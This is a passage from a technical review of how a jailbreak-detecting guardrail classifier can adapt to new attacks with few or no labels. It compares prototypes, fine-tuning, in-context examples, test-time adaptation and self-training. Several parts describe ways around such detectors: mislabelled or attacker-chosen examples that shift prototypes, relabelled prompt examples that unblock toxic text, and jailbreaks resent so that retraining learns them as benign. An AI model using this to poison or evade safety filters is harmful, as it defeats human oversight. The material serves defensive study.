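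If the fifth example is really a benign prompt at (2, −3) that somebody mislabelled, the attack prototype moves to (6, 1). The new prompt is now only 2.4 units from it, so its attack probability rises to 59% and the classifier flags it. The mislabelled example is 5 units from the correct example it replaces on each axis, so it moves the mean of five examples by 1 unit on each axis. With 50 examples, it would have moved the mean by 0.1. An attacker who could choose the bad example would place it further away.

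Correct labels don't guarantee a useful prototype either. *One-Way Prototypical Networks* (2019) describes this problem for detectors that separate one class of interest from everything else. "Everything else" is so varied that a few random examples represent it badly. Benign prompts, for example, include recipes, computer code and homework questions, and their average may not be close to any of them. The operator could keep several benign prototypes, but would then need labelled examples for each.

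### A retrained last layer

The last layer of a two-class network usually computes w·f(x) + b, where f(x) is the list of features the network extracts from input x, w has one weight per feature, and b is a single number. A positive result means "attack". To retrain the layer, the operator runs the labelled examples through the frozen network once, saves their features, and adjusts w and b until the layer classifies the examples correctly. With 2,560 features, the new layer has 2,561 numbers and takes seconds to train.

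Prototypes are a special case. Expanding the squared distances to the two prototypes gives

‖f(x) − c₀‖² − ‖f(x) − c₁‖² = 2(c₁ − c₀)·f(x) + a constant

so choosing the nearer prototype is the same as using a last layer with w fixed at 2(c₁ − c₀). Retraining lets w take any value, so it can ignore a feature that varies a lot within each class, which the prototypes can't do.

With 2,560 features and only ten examples, some choice of the last layer's weights w will almost always classify all ten correctly, even if several labels are wrong. Developers therefore add a penalty on large weights, which makes the layer less sensitive to any one example. The layer's VC dimension d is 2,561, so under the worst-case formula √(d/n), about n = 256,000 labels are needed to reduce the error caused by limited data to 0.1. Far fewer may be enough in practice, because good features usually separate the classes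 much better than in the worst case. But if the network gives a jailbreak and an innocent question nearly identical features, no last layer can separate them reliably.

### Low-rank updates and full fine-tuning

To change the features themselves, the operator has to change the network's inner weights. Most of these are in large matrices. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each matrix W as it is and adds a correction:

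W′ = W + BA

The correction to the weight matrix W is the product BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns, it contains about 6.6 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 40,960, about 0.6% as many. B starts at zero, so the model behaves as before until training begins. The operator can store the correction separately and subtract it later.

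LoRA saves memory more than it saves computation, because each training step still runs the examples forwards and backwards through the whole network. A model with 3 billion parameters takes 6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, and a common training algorithm also stores a gradient, two running averages and a more precise copy for each one. This brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, or 48 gigabytes. LoRA stores these extra values only for B and A.

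When training data is plentiful, LoRA loses little accuracy compared with full fine-tuning. *Shieldstral* (2026), which presents a 3-billion-parameter safety classifier, compares the two by F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. LoRA scored 87.1% and full fine-tuning 87.8% on one validation set, while LoRA led by 84.4% to 83.9% on another. The training data ran to tens of millions of examples, so these scores are little evidence of how well either method learns from five. LoRA corrections to 100 such matrices would still have about 4 million adjustable numbers, enough to memorise five examples without learning what they have in common. Full fine-tuning can also memorise the examples, and after either kind of update the classifier may miss attacks that it used to catch.

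### Meta-learning as preparation

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) trains on many practice tasks to find starting weights that work well after a few training steps on a few examples. For practice task i, let Sᵢ be the loss on its support set and Qᵢ the loss on its query set.

1. In the inner loop, the model starts from weights θ and takes a training step on the support set: θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Sᵢ(θ). There may be several such steps.
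2. In the outer loop, the developers test the adapted weights on the query sets and change the starting weights to lower the total loss: θ ← θ − β∇Σ Qᵢ(θᵢ′).

Here α and β are step sizes, and the second gradient is with respect to θ. After deployment, only the inner loop runs. The outer loop takes a lot of computation because its gradient depends on how θ affects the inner step. By the chain rule, the gradient for one task is (I − αHᵢ)∇Qᵢ(θᵢ′), where Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of Sᵢ. First-order MAML drops αHᵢ to save computation. Another variant, Reptile, takes several inner steps and then moves θ part of the way towards the adapted weights.

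An example with a single weight shows the benefit. Let the loss be ½θ² on task A and 4.5(θ − 10)² on task B, with the same loss for support and query, and let α = 0.1. Ordinary training minimises the sum of the two losses, which gives θ = 9. One inner step from there leaves a total loss of about 32.9, nearly all of it on task A. MAML gives θ = 1, and one step from there leaves a total of about 4.1. Its starting point is close to A's best weight because a step covers only a tenth of the distance to that weight but nine tenths of the distance to B's. First-order MAML gives θ = 5 and a total of about 11.3 after one step. Before adaptation, MAML's starting point is much worse than the ordinary one, with a total loss of 365 compared with 45.

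The benefit depends on the new task resembling the practice tasks. For a new task with loss ½(θ − 50)², one step from θ = 1 leaves a loss of 972, while one step from the ordinary θ = 9 leaves 681.

### Radio signals under attack

Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (*Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, 2025) tested this kind of preparation on a classifier that identifies how a radio signal encodes its data. They trained it on one public dataset and deployed it on another with harder signal conditions, using the seven encoding schemes that both datasets contain. An attacker without access to the classifier designed small disturbances on a substitute network and added them to the signals.

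The researchers paired five attack methods with 11 substitute networks, making 55 combinations. Each practice task used one of 50 combinations, and the researchers tested on the other five. Each method appears in 11 combinations, so holding out five can't remove any method from training. The test attacks, which the researchers describe as completely unseen, were therefore new versions of familiar methods. Meta-learning should do best in that situation.

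After deployment, the classifier adapted using a few labelled signals per class and many unlabelled signals from the new dataset, along with the original training data. It trained on the labels from both datasets while a second network learned to predict from the classifier's features which dataset each signal came from. The classifier also learned to change its features to make this prediction harder. This form of domain adaptation favours features that the two datasets share.

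The table shows the share of signals the classifier got wrong. The last two columns show how many labelled examples per class each version needed to reach roughly the same accuracy, and how long that update took.

| Preparation | No adaptation | 5 per class | 10 per class | Examples needed per class | Update time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean signals | 79.6% | 62.4% | 56.1% | 26 | 2.892 s |
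| Standard adversarial training | 66.0% | 55.8% | 52.0% | 15 | 1.749 s |
| Meta-learning with attacks | 53.6% | 46.5% | 39.1% | 5 | 0.464 s |

With seven classes, meta-learning needed 35 labels for an update, compared with 105 and 182 for the other methods. Preparation took 610 seconds, compared with 420 for standard adversarial training. Faster updates would make up the extra 190 seconds after about 148 updates, so the main benefit is that each update needs fewer labels.

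The meta-learned classifier had much of its advantage before it saw any new labels. Without adapting, it made fewer errors than the adversarially trained classifier did after adapting to five examples per class. Domain adaptation made a smaller difference. Ordinary fine-tuning of the meta-learned classifier needed eight examples per class instead of five, and took 0.424 seconds.

The lowest error rate, 39.1%, is far better than the 85.7% expected from guessing among seven classes, but it is still too high for most uses. Some of the remaining errors may come from signals too noisy for any classifier to identify. Unlike an adaptive attacker, the attacker here also didn't change its method in response to the update.

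### Labelled examples in the prompt

With in-context learning, a language model classifies a text using a prompt that describes the task, gives some labelled examples and ends with the text to classify. The operator adapts the model by editing the prompt, without changing the model's weights.

Zhang, Zhang and Mi (*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, 2025) tested putting examples in a model's prompt to detect three kinds of unwanted text: toxic comments, spam and negative reviews. With 128 random examples in the prompt, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached an F1 of 97.1% on toxic comments. BERT, an older language model that they fine-tuned on 4,000 labelled comments, reached 96.9%. On spam, BERT did better, at 98.5% against 97.0%.

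To simulate a new category, they gave Llama examples of only spam and negative reviews, then added zero to eight toxic comments to the prompt. With enough examples of the other two categories, Llama blocked over 98% of toxic comments even with no toxic examples in the prompt. With few examples of those categories, adding one or two toxic comments improved blocking sharply, and increasing that to four or eight helped little more. Performance on the original two categories stayed stable. However, Llama had almost certainly read plenty of abusive text during its original training, so these results may not carry over to an attack that is new to the model itself.

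Unblocking a category was harder. Labelling one or two toxic comments as benign in the prompt made the model allow such comments only if the prompt had few other examples. If it had many, four or more relabelled comments were needed. When the prompt contained 128 other examples, eight relabelled comments and a statement that toxic text was acceptable, the model let through about 99% of toxic comments.

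Adding more examples to the prompt sometimes lowered the share of harmful texts the model blocked. Zhang and colleagues also altered the words of known harmful texts at random and measured how many altered versions the model blocked. For toxic and negative texts, including one altered version in the prompt raised the rate above 99%. For spam, the model blocked about 98% with no altered versions in the prompt, but with four it blocked under 90% of the most heavily altered texts. The researchers suggest that the four versions differed too much from one another to show a consistent pattern.

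Results were also worse on real posts from Mastodon, a social network. With 48 examples from the public datasets, F1 fell from 88.7% on those datasets to 79.5% on Mastodon, where the false positive rate was 20.3%. Using examples from Mastodon itself raised the false positive rate to 22.4%. Adding a short reason for each label, written by another language model, cut it to 1.9%, but the share of harmful posts caught fell from 83.6% to 80.0%. Half of the test posts came from those a similar classifier had flagged, so the false positive rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic. Still, a 1.9% rate on the guardrail's traffic would mean about 19,000 false alarms a day.

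The examples also lengthen every prompt, by 2,400 tokens for 48 examples of 50 tokens each. An operator can save the model's computation for a fixed set of examples and reuse it, but not if the system picks different examples for each input. In tests that combined all three categories, picking examples similar to the input helped when the prompt had few examples, but random examples did better when it had many.

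### A rewritten policy

The operator can also describe the new category in words and give no examples. *Shieldstral* puts the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, followed by the text. The model compares its internal scores for the two answers, z(yes) and z(no):

s = exp(z(yes)) / (exp(z(yes)) + exp(z(no)))

It flags the text if s is above 0.5. Changing the policy means changing the question, and the model still produces only one word.

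A model needs a lot of training before it can follow a new policy. The developers trained theirs on about 54.1 million examples, many of which pair the same text with different questions. For example, a text about arson gets "yes" for a question about violence and "no" for one about a neighbouring category. This teaches the model to answer the question instead of flagging anything harmful. On a validation set of unfamiliar policies, the original language model caught nothing. Training on public data gave an F1 of 61.1%, and adding generated pairs raised it to 84.4%.

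The final version, which averages the weights of several models, scored 91.3% on the test set. A 20-billion-parameter model scored 94.1%, but it takes longer because it writes out its reasoning before answering. The test policies used different categories from the training ones, but ten of their 12 broad groups had a loose counterpart in training, and jailbreaks weren't among them. The test therefore measures how well the model handles new boundaries between mostly familiar harms. An operator facing a new jailbreak would also have to describe it well enough for the model to recognise it, which may be hard on the first day.

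*SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to images by adding new categories to the policy in the prompt. After each round of training, another language model also looks at the images the classifier got wrong and adds a category to the policy if the existing ones don't cover them.

### Costs compared

The memory figures below assume a filter with 3 billion parameters, 2,560 features and two classes, with each number stored in two bytes. The low-rank row assumes eight-column corrections to 100 matrices. The last column gives numbers from the experiments above, where available.

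| What changes | Memory for the update | Extra work per input | How to undo it | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | One number | None | Restore the old number | A few attacks |
| Nearest neighbours | 512 KB for 100 examples | 100 distances | Delete the examples | 50 per class in kNNGuard |
| Prototypes | 10 KB | Two distances | Subtract the examples from the mean | One or more per class |
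| Last layer | 5 KB | None | Restore the old layer | Depends on the features |
| Low-rank correction | 8 MB | None once added to the weights | Subtract the correction | Unclear for small numbers |
| All weights | 6 GB | None | Reload the old copy | 8 to 57 per class for radio signals |
| Examples in the prompt | A few KB of text | Up to thousands of tokens | Delete the examples | 1 to 8, added to existing ones |
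| Policy in the prompt | A sentence | A few tokens | Restore the old wording | None |

Checking an update can take longer than computing it. At 50 milliseconds a prompt, running 3,000 benign test prompts through the filter one after another takes two and a half minutes. If the network's inner weights stay fixed, the operator can save the features of those prompts, about 15 megabytes, and test a new threshold, store, prototype or last layer in under a second. Changing the inner weights or the filter's own prompt alters the features, so the operator has to run all 3,000 test prompts again.

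The methods also differ in how easily the operator can undo a bad label discovered weeks later. If the method stores examples or averages them into a mean, the operator can remove the bad example without changing later updates. With repeated fine-tuning, each later update started from weights that the bad label had already influenced, so the operator has to restore the last copy saved before that label was used and redo every update since.

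## What can a model learn from inputs that nobody has labelled?

Staff can label one guardrail prompt in 20,000. The other prompts still contain information about how the traffic is changing, and test-time adaptation methods are designed to use it. Without labels, the training signal has to come from the inputs or the model's own output. These methods can recover a lot of accuracy within a few hundred batches, but many eventually leave the model worse than it would be without adaptation.

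Most of the evidence concerns photographs. The usual test, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity to pictures from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) reports that ResNet-50, a common image network, classifies 76.1% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly but only 18% of corrupted ones.

### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

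Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers. For each feature x, such a layer subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

x′ = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

Normally μ and σ come from the training data. The simplest kind of test-time adaptation replaces them with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch.

Suppose a feature had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and fog halves every value and adds 8. A value of 14, two standard deviations above the mean, becomes 15, and a value of 6, two below, becomes 11. With the training statistics, the layer places these values 2.5 and 0.5 standard deviations above the mean. The foggy batch has a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 1, and normalizing with these instead restores the original +2 and −2.

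*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) found that this step alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the most severe corruptions from 18.0% to 31.5%. The step needs no training and carries nothing over from one batch to the next, so errors can't build up.

But the batch has to be large and varied. The mean of B independent values with standard deviation σ has a standard error of σ/√B, which is 12.5% of σ for a batch of 64 and 50% for a batch of four. If a feature is 4 for dogs and 0 for cats, an evenly mixed batch has a mean of 2, and subtracting it leaves dogs at 2 and cats at −2. A batch of only dogs has a mean of 4, so subtracting it leaves 0 and removes the evidence that they are dogs. Consecutive video frames can easily produce such a batch. Researchers now test for these problems. For example, *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) includes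 streams with shifting class frequencies, mixed corruptions and batches of one.

A guardrail built on a language model usually can't use this method. Language models mostly use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics within a single input, so there are no batch statistics to replace. An operator could still adapt the model's normalisation scales and shifts.

### Entropy minimisation

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, went a step further and trained γ and β during use. Their loss is the entropy of the model's predictions, where p(c) is the probability the model gives to class c:

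H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class, and highest when it spreads it evenly. Tent works as follows.

1. A batch arrives. The model recomputes μ and σ in every normalisation layer and predicts a class for each input.
2. Those predictions stand. Tent computes their average entropy.
3. It takes one gradient step on γ and β to lower the entropy. They make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and the rest stay fixed.
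4. The next batch goes through the changed model.

Suppose a model has one normalised feature v and two classes, and gives "dog" the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = γv + β. The derivative of the entropy with respect to z is −z·p(1 − p). A gradient descent step on the entropy therefore multiplies the batch averages of z·p(1 − p)·v and z·p(1 − p) by the step size, and adds the first result to γ and the second to β. With γ = 2, β = −0.1 and a step size of 2, a step on the four inputs below changes γ to 2.26 and β to 0.04.

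| Feature v | Probability of "dog" before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| 0.6 | 75.0% | 80.2% |
| 0.0 | 47.5% | 51.0% |
| −1.6 | 3.6% | 2.7% |

The average entropy falls from 0.45 to 0.41, and the third input switches from "cat" to "dog", whether or not it is a dog. It switches because the two fairly confident "dog" predictions push β up more than the very confident "cat" prediction pushes it down. The "cat" prediction has less effect because p(1 − p) is tiny when the model is nearly certain.

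Wang and colleagues justified the loss by showing that confident predictions on corrupted images were more often correct. On ImageNet-C, averaged over severity levels, Tent reduced the error rate to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputed statistics alone. It also reduced errors from 18.2% to 10.0% when a model trained on photographed house numbers had to read handwritten digits. But confidence is a poor guide when most predictions are already wrong. A model trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of house numbers before adaptation and 79.8% after Tent.

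### Auxiliary tasks and averaged teachers

Test-time training, an older method, uses an auxiliary task whose labels a program can generate. For example, the program can rotate a picture, and the network learns to predict the rotation. Xiao and Snoek describe the network as having shared layers, a branch for the main task and a branch for the auxiliary task. Developers first train all three parts on the sum of the two tasks' losses. During use, the main branch stays fixed, and the shared layers train on the auxiliary loss for each new input. If corrupted pictures make the shared layers' output less useful, training them to recognise rotations again may also help the main branch.

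Test-time training requires developers to plan for adaptation before the original training, and improving too much on the auxiliary task can reduce performance on the main one. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images, test-time training had an error rate of 17.5%, compared with 14.3% for Tent and 40.8% without adaptation.

A model can also train on pseudo-labels. To make these steadier, many methods keep two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The teacher predicts a label for each input, the student trains on it, and the teacher's weights then move slightly towards the student's:

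teacher ← m · teacher + (1 − m) · student

With the usual m = 0.999, the teacher is roughly an average of the student's weights over the last thousand updates, which smooths out individual bad updates. The original weights make up 37% of this average after 1,000 updates and less than 1% after 5,000, so the teacher eventually depends almost entirely on what the student has learned from it.

### How adaptation collapses

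Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, split each student update into the step that true labels would have produced and an error caused by wrong pseudo-labels. Those errors enter the teacher through the average, which makes its next labels worse and the student's next errors larger. Entropy minimisation has a similar loop without a teacher. An update can raise the model's confidence in a wrong prediction from 80% to 85%, for example, and shift its predictions on similar inputs towards the same wrong label.

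A model that gives every input the same class with complete certainty has zero entropy, so it minimises Tent's loss. For the guardrail, that would mean calling every prompt benign. Only about one in 156 batches of 64 prompts contains an attack, so almost nothing would counteract this collapse. Overall accuracy wouldn't reveal it, because attacks are so rare.

Early benchmarks were too short to show this. The standard one placed the 15 most severe ImageNet-C corruptions one after another, for a total of 750,000 images. Press and colleagues built Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), which is ten times as long. Each image has two corruptions, one fading in as the other fades out. They adjusted the severities so that an unadapted ResNet-50 had an accuracy of about 34%, 17% or 2% throughout, depending on the difficulty level, so any fall in accuracy comes from the adaptation and not from harder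 images. They defined collapse as accuracy below the unadapted model's, and Tent collapsed at every level.

They also looked for a sign that could warn of collapse without labels. The trained weights kept growing during entropy minimisation, but the sharp growth came only after accuracy had collapsed, too late to serve as a warning.

### Filters, anchors and resets

Methods for preventing collapse mostly discard unreliable inputs or hold the model near its original weights. EATA does both, skipping any prediction whose entropy exceeds 0.4 times the maximum and penalizing movement away from the original weights. With 1,000 classes, that threshold is about the entropy of a prediction spread evenly over 16 classes. EATA also skips predictions that resemble the average of earlier ones. ETA is the same method without the penalty. CoTTA uses an averaged teacher and restores a random 0.1% of the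 weights to their original values at each step. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), SAR looks for weights in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights don't raise the entropy much.

Filtering doesn't remove confident errors. With two classes, the same entropy limit accepts any prediction with at least about 92% confidence. If the guardrail gave a new jailbreak a 5% probability of being an attack, the jailbreak would pass the check, and the update would lower that probability further.

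Press and colleagues tried a much simpler method, RDumb, which runs ETA and restores all the original weights every 1,000 steps. The table gives accuracy with ResNet-50.

| Method | Shorter benchmark | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recomputed statistics | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
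| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA looks better than EATA on the shorter benchmark, but its accuracy falls to about 1% at medium difficulty on the longer one, CCC. Recomputing the statistics alone beats Tent and CoTTA at every difficulty level of CCC.

Resetting loses little accuracy because ETA adapts fast. It reached its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then slowly got worse. In a separate test, accuracy was similar with resets every 1,000 steps (46.7%) and every 2,000 steps (46.4%), but fell to 42.1% with resets every 125 steps. On the hardest version of CCC, however, one of the nine networks tested did worse with RDumb (8.0%) than without adaptation (9.3%).

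More recent work supports keeping the original weights. Sójka and colleagues repeated the 15-corruption sequence 20 times. A student that learned to match an averaged teacher scored 27.3% on the normal sequence but 7.9% on the long one. With the teacher frozen at its original weights, the student scored 28.8% on the normal sequence and 31.3% on the long one. But the frozen teacher still recomputed its normalisation statistics for each batch, and Press and colleagues got about 31.3% from recomputed statistics alone, so training the student may have added very little. With a different loss, which pulls together the features of two altered copies of the same image, the student reached 36.9% on the long sequence.

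They also tried a very slow teacher, with m = 0.9999. It did better than a frozen teacher over 20 repetitions but much worse after 100. An operator who tuned m on a month of data could therefore pick a value that fails in the second year. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* notes that most evaluations still cover no more than tens of shifts, and calls for tests with hundreds or thousands.

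### Pretrained vision-language models

Much recent work adapts models such as CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with short descriptions like "a photo of a dog". *Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations* (2025) divides the methods into two main groups. Prompt-based methods adjust the numbers that represent the description. TPT, an early example, makes 64 altered views of one picture, keeps those with confident predictions, and adjusts these numbers to lower the entropy of the average prediction. Cache-based methods store features of past inputs and compare new inputs with them. They resemble the nearest-neighbour classifier from the previous section, but use pseudo-labels instead of human ones.

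*The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 such methods under the same conditions. On ten datasets of specialised categories, such as aircraft and flowers, a CLIP model averaged 55.8% accuracy without adaptation and 57.8% with TPT. None of the later methods that adapt to one picture at a time beat TPT there. The best method that uses earlier inputs, ECALP, reached 59.4%. Gains were sometimes larger on variants of ImageNet. With SigLIP, a similar model with a different training loss, one method raised average accuracy on those variants from 67.3% to 72.4% but lowered it on the specialised datasets.

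Adaptation also made the model's confidence scores less reliable. Sheng and colleagues found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the specialised datasets was 5.7 points for unadapted CLIP, 11.3 with TPT and 32.2 with ECALP, the most accurate method. This is a serious drawback if an operator uses the scores to set a threshold or to choose what staff review.

Finally, they mixed adversarial examples into the stream. Five of the eight methods that use earlier inputs lost more than one point of accuracy on average. In the worst case, one cache-based method fell from 35.8% to 14.8% on satellite images, below the unadapted model's 23.1%. The researchers suspect that some methods store the adversarial images in memory and then compare ordinary images with them.

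### When the stream doesn't wait

Most evaluations wait for the model to finish adapting to one batch before sending the next. Sreeram and colleagues instead released a batch of 64 images every 39.9 milliseconds, about as fast as an unadapted ResNet-50 could process them on their graphics card. The model always took the newest batch and missed any that arrived and expired while it was busy. Its score was the share of batches it processed multiplied by its accuracy on them. NEO adjusts the network's features directly, while CMF uses gradients and had the highest accuracy on ten of the 15 corruptions when time was unlimited.

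| Method | Time per batch | Batches served | Accuracy on those | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 38.7 ms | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| NEO | 38.8 ms | 100% | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| Recomputed statistics | 41.1 ms | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 97.1 ms | 41.2% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
| ETA | 97.7 ms | 41.0% | 45.6% | 18.7% |
| CMF | 160.1 ms | 25.1% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| SAR | 195.2 ms | 20.6% | 37.6% | 7.8% |

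Tent is more than twice as accurate as the unadapted model on the batches it serves, but it scores lower because of its delay. Nearly all of that delay comes from the backward pass that computes the gradient, which runs after the model has made its prediction. Methods that need only forward passes avoid this delay. Such methods also exist for other tasks. For example, *Reward-Guided Semantic Evolution for Test-time Adaptive Object Detection* (2026) adapts an object detector in a single forward pass per image.

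Forward-only methods don't always help. LAME, which adjusts the output probabilities, did worse than no adaptation in all 240 of Sreeram and colleagues' time-limited tests. It suits streams in which neighbouring inputs are related, but these tests shuffled the images. Gradient methods come out ahead when time limits are mild. One of them, ETA, did best in 103 of the 240 tests, mostly under such limits. When batches arrived four times more slowly, the methods ranked almost the same as with unlimited time.

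The penalty also depends on what happens to inputs that arrive during an update. In an earlier protocol by Alfarra and others, a fallback model classifies these inputs, so a slow method adapts less often but every input still gets a prediction. *MIRA* (2026) used that protocol and found that Tent's accuracy fell only from 42.7% to 39.0%.

The guardrail receives a million prompts a day, or one every 86 milliseconds on average. If it takes 50 milliseconds to screen each prompt, one machine can keep up. If entropy minimisation slowed it by the same factor as Tent slowed ResNet-50, each prompt would take about 121 milliseconds, and the machine could screen only about 71% of the prompts. The operator would need to add a second machine, or update a copy of the filter in the background and swap it in later.

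Stopping adaptation partway through can also reduce accuracy. Sreeram and colleagues gave each method one second of extra computing time per corruption and then froze the model. Five of the six gradient methods fell to 0.1% accuracy, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, because their stored normalisation statistics came from too few batches. The sixth, which had kept the statistics from training, scored 32.2%.

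### Ten months of jailbreaks

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a jailbreak detector can keep up with new attacks using its own labels. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated between February and December 2023. The benign prompts came from a public record of chatbot conversations. The researchers took about 900 of the jailbreaks from online forums and checked these by hand.

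The other 3,000 are simulated traffic. A website had listed 76 suitable jailbreak texts with votes from its users, and archived copies show how the votes changed. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks. On average, half the draws favoured the texts with the most votes, to represent novices. The rest favoured the texts gaining votes fastest, to represent users who follow the latest trends. The researchers then combined each text with a different harmful request.

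The detector was a language model with 3 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on the first month of data with human labels. If they never retrained it, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. To keep it current, they used self-training:

1. Each week, the current detector labels all the new prompts.
2. Those prompts join the training set with the predicted labels, which nobody corrects.
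3. A new detector trains on everything collected so far, including the human labels from the first month, and handles the following week.

Over the whole period, this cut the false negative rate from about 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining every week on human labels for every prompt did no better. Retraining monthly was just as good in the final month.

This worked where Tent collapses because the human labels stay in the training set as an anchor and the first detector was already very accurate. The researchers' other experiments suggest that the first detector's accuracy matters a lot. The table shows the share of jailbreaks each version caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

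| Detector | Never retrained | Weekly, own labels | Weekly, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| The same, starting from one week of human labels | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| The same network frozen, training only the last layer | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |
| A model a third of the size | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |

Every version ends up at about the same level when retrained on human labels, but only the strongest one reaches that level when retrained on its own labels. Retraining on only the most uncertain half of the new prompts also removed the benefit, giving 97.8%. Most of these experiments ran only once, and repeated runs of the detector without retraining varied by about two points, so the small differences between the first two columns mean little. The gaps between the last two columns in the lower rows are more convincing.

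Self-training is much easier when attacks are common, and jailbreaks make up 17% of this dataset but only 0.01% of the guardrail's traffic. The dataset has about 90 jailbreaks and 450 benign prompts a week, so a false positive rate of 0.1% produces roughly one wrong "attack" label every two weeks. If the guardrail trained on its own flags at the same false positive rate, 92% of its "attack" examples would be wrong. It would need a much stricter threshold for pseudo-labels, or staff to check them.

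The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks also reuse 76 texts, changing only the harmful request. Once the detector has learned a text, each reuse counts as another detection, so a 99.7% detection rate here is weaker evidence than the same rate on thousands of unrelated attacks.

### Monitoring for new kinds of attack

Self-training works only if each week's attacks resemble earlier ones closely enough for the old detector to label them correctly. Piet and colleagues tested it on two published methods that generate jailbreaks automatically, neither of which appears in the dataset. Of the attempts that produced harmful answers, the self-trained detector caught only 10% from one method and 14% from the other. It would have added the rest to its training set labelled benign.

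A second system, the active monitor, therefore looks at what a prompt does to a language model instead of how it is worded. It examines only prompts that have already drawn a harmful answer. A language model separates the reusable part of the prompt from the specific request. The monitor then combines the reusable part with ten other harmful requests, each for a different type of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small language model. If the answers cover at least five types of harm, the monitor flags the original prompt as a jailbreak. A prompt that gets harmful answers of only one type is probably not a general-purpose jailbreak.

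The monitor needs no labelled examples or training. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers (the paper's introduction mislabels this figure as the true positive rate). It missed 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts, including those that failed. Against the two automated jailbreak methods, it caught 51% and 79% of successful attempts, several times as many as the self-trained detector did.

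It can't replace the detector, because it works only after the model has answered, so the first successful uses of an attack get through. On the guardrail's traffic, a 1% false positive rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms a day. If staff spent their 50 labels a day on a random sample of these alarms, they would find about one attack every two days, compared with one every 200 days in a random sample of all prompts. Some of these would be attacks that the detector misses. Automatically combining the two systems raised the detection rate on the dataset from 99.8% to 99.9%, and the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%.

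All these results assume that attackers don't know about the detector, or at least don't design jailbreaks to get past it. The dataset also covers only single-message, human-written jailbreaks from 2023, which changed slowly. An attacker who knows about the weekly retraining can look for a jailbreak that the detector classifies as benign and send it repeatedly, and the next version will be trained on every copy as a harmless example.

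## Which inputs should be labelled when only a few can be?

Staff can correct a detector's labels before it trains on them, but the guardrail's staff have time to read only 50 prompts a day. The value of their work depends heavily on which 50 they read.

### What a few labels add

In *Enhancing Test Time Adaptation with Few-shot Guidance*, Luo, Xin and colleagues (2024) compared learning from a few labelled images with adapting to unlabelled ones. One of their datasets, OfficeHome, has pictures of 65 kinds of object in four styles, including clip art and ordinary photographs. They trained a network on three styles and tested it on the fourth. Fine-tuning the network on 65 labelled pictures in the fourth style, one for each kind of object, gave better accuracy than Tent, a method that uses only unlabelled pictures.

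Their full method has two stages.

1. Before deployment, the network trains on the support set. To reduce overfitting, the method creates extra examples by giving one picture's features a mean and standard deviation partway towards another picture's. These statistics mostly reflect style, so the class label should stay correct.
2. During use, the network assigns pseudo-labels to each batch and discards the least confident ones. It trains on the rest only where the nearest class prototype gives the same answer. The prototypes start from the support set and move as the network accepts new inputs.

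The table gives accuracy on OfficeHome and two similar datasets, PACS with seven classes and DomainNet with 345. Among the methods that use no labels, TSD had the highest average accuracy.

| Method | OfficeHome | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 67.4% | 84.5% | 45.2% |
| Tent | 68.0% | 87.4% | 44.7% |
| TSD | 68.7% | 89.4% | 47.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the support set, then Tent | 73.2% | 88.2% | 45.4% |
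| Both stages | 76.5% | 91.4% | 51.6% |

On OfficeHome, the first stage added 6.6 points and the second added 2.5, so most of the gain came from the labels. Mixing the feature statistics added only about 0.4 points.

However, these results use 5 to 16 labels per class. For OfficeHome, that means 325 to 1,040 labels, or about 8% to 27% of the pictures in an average style. The method also needs examples of every class before deployment, but an operator facing a new jailbreak must first find an example of it.

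### Signs of a new kind of input

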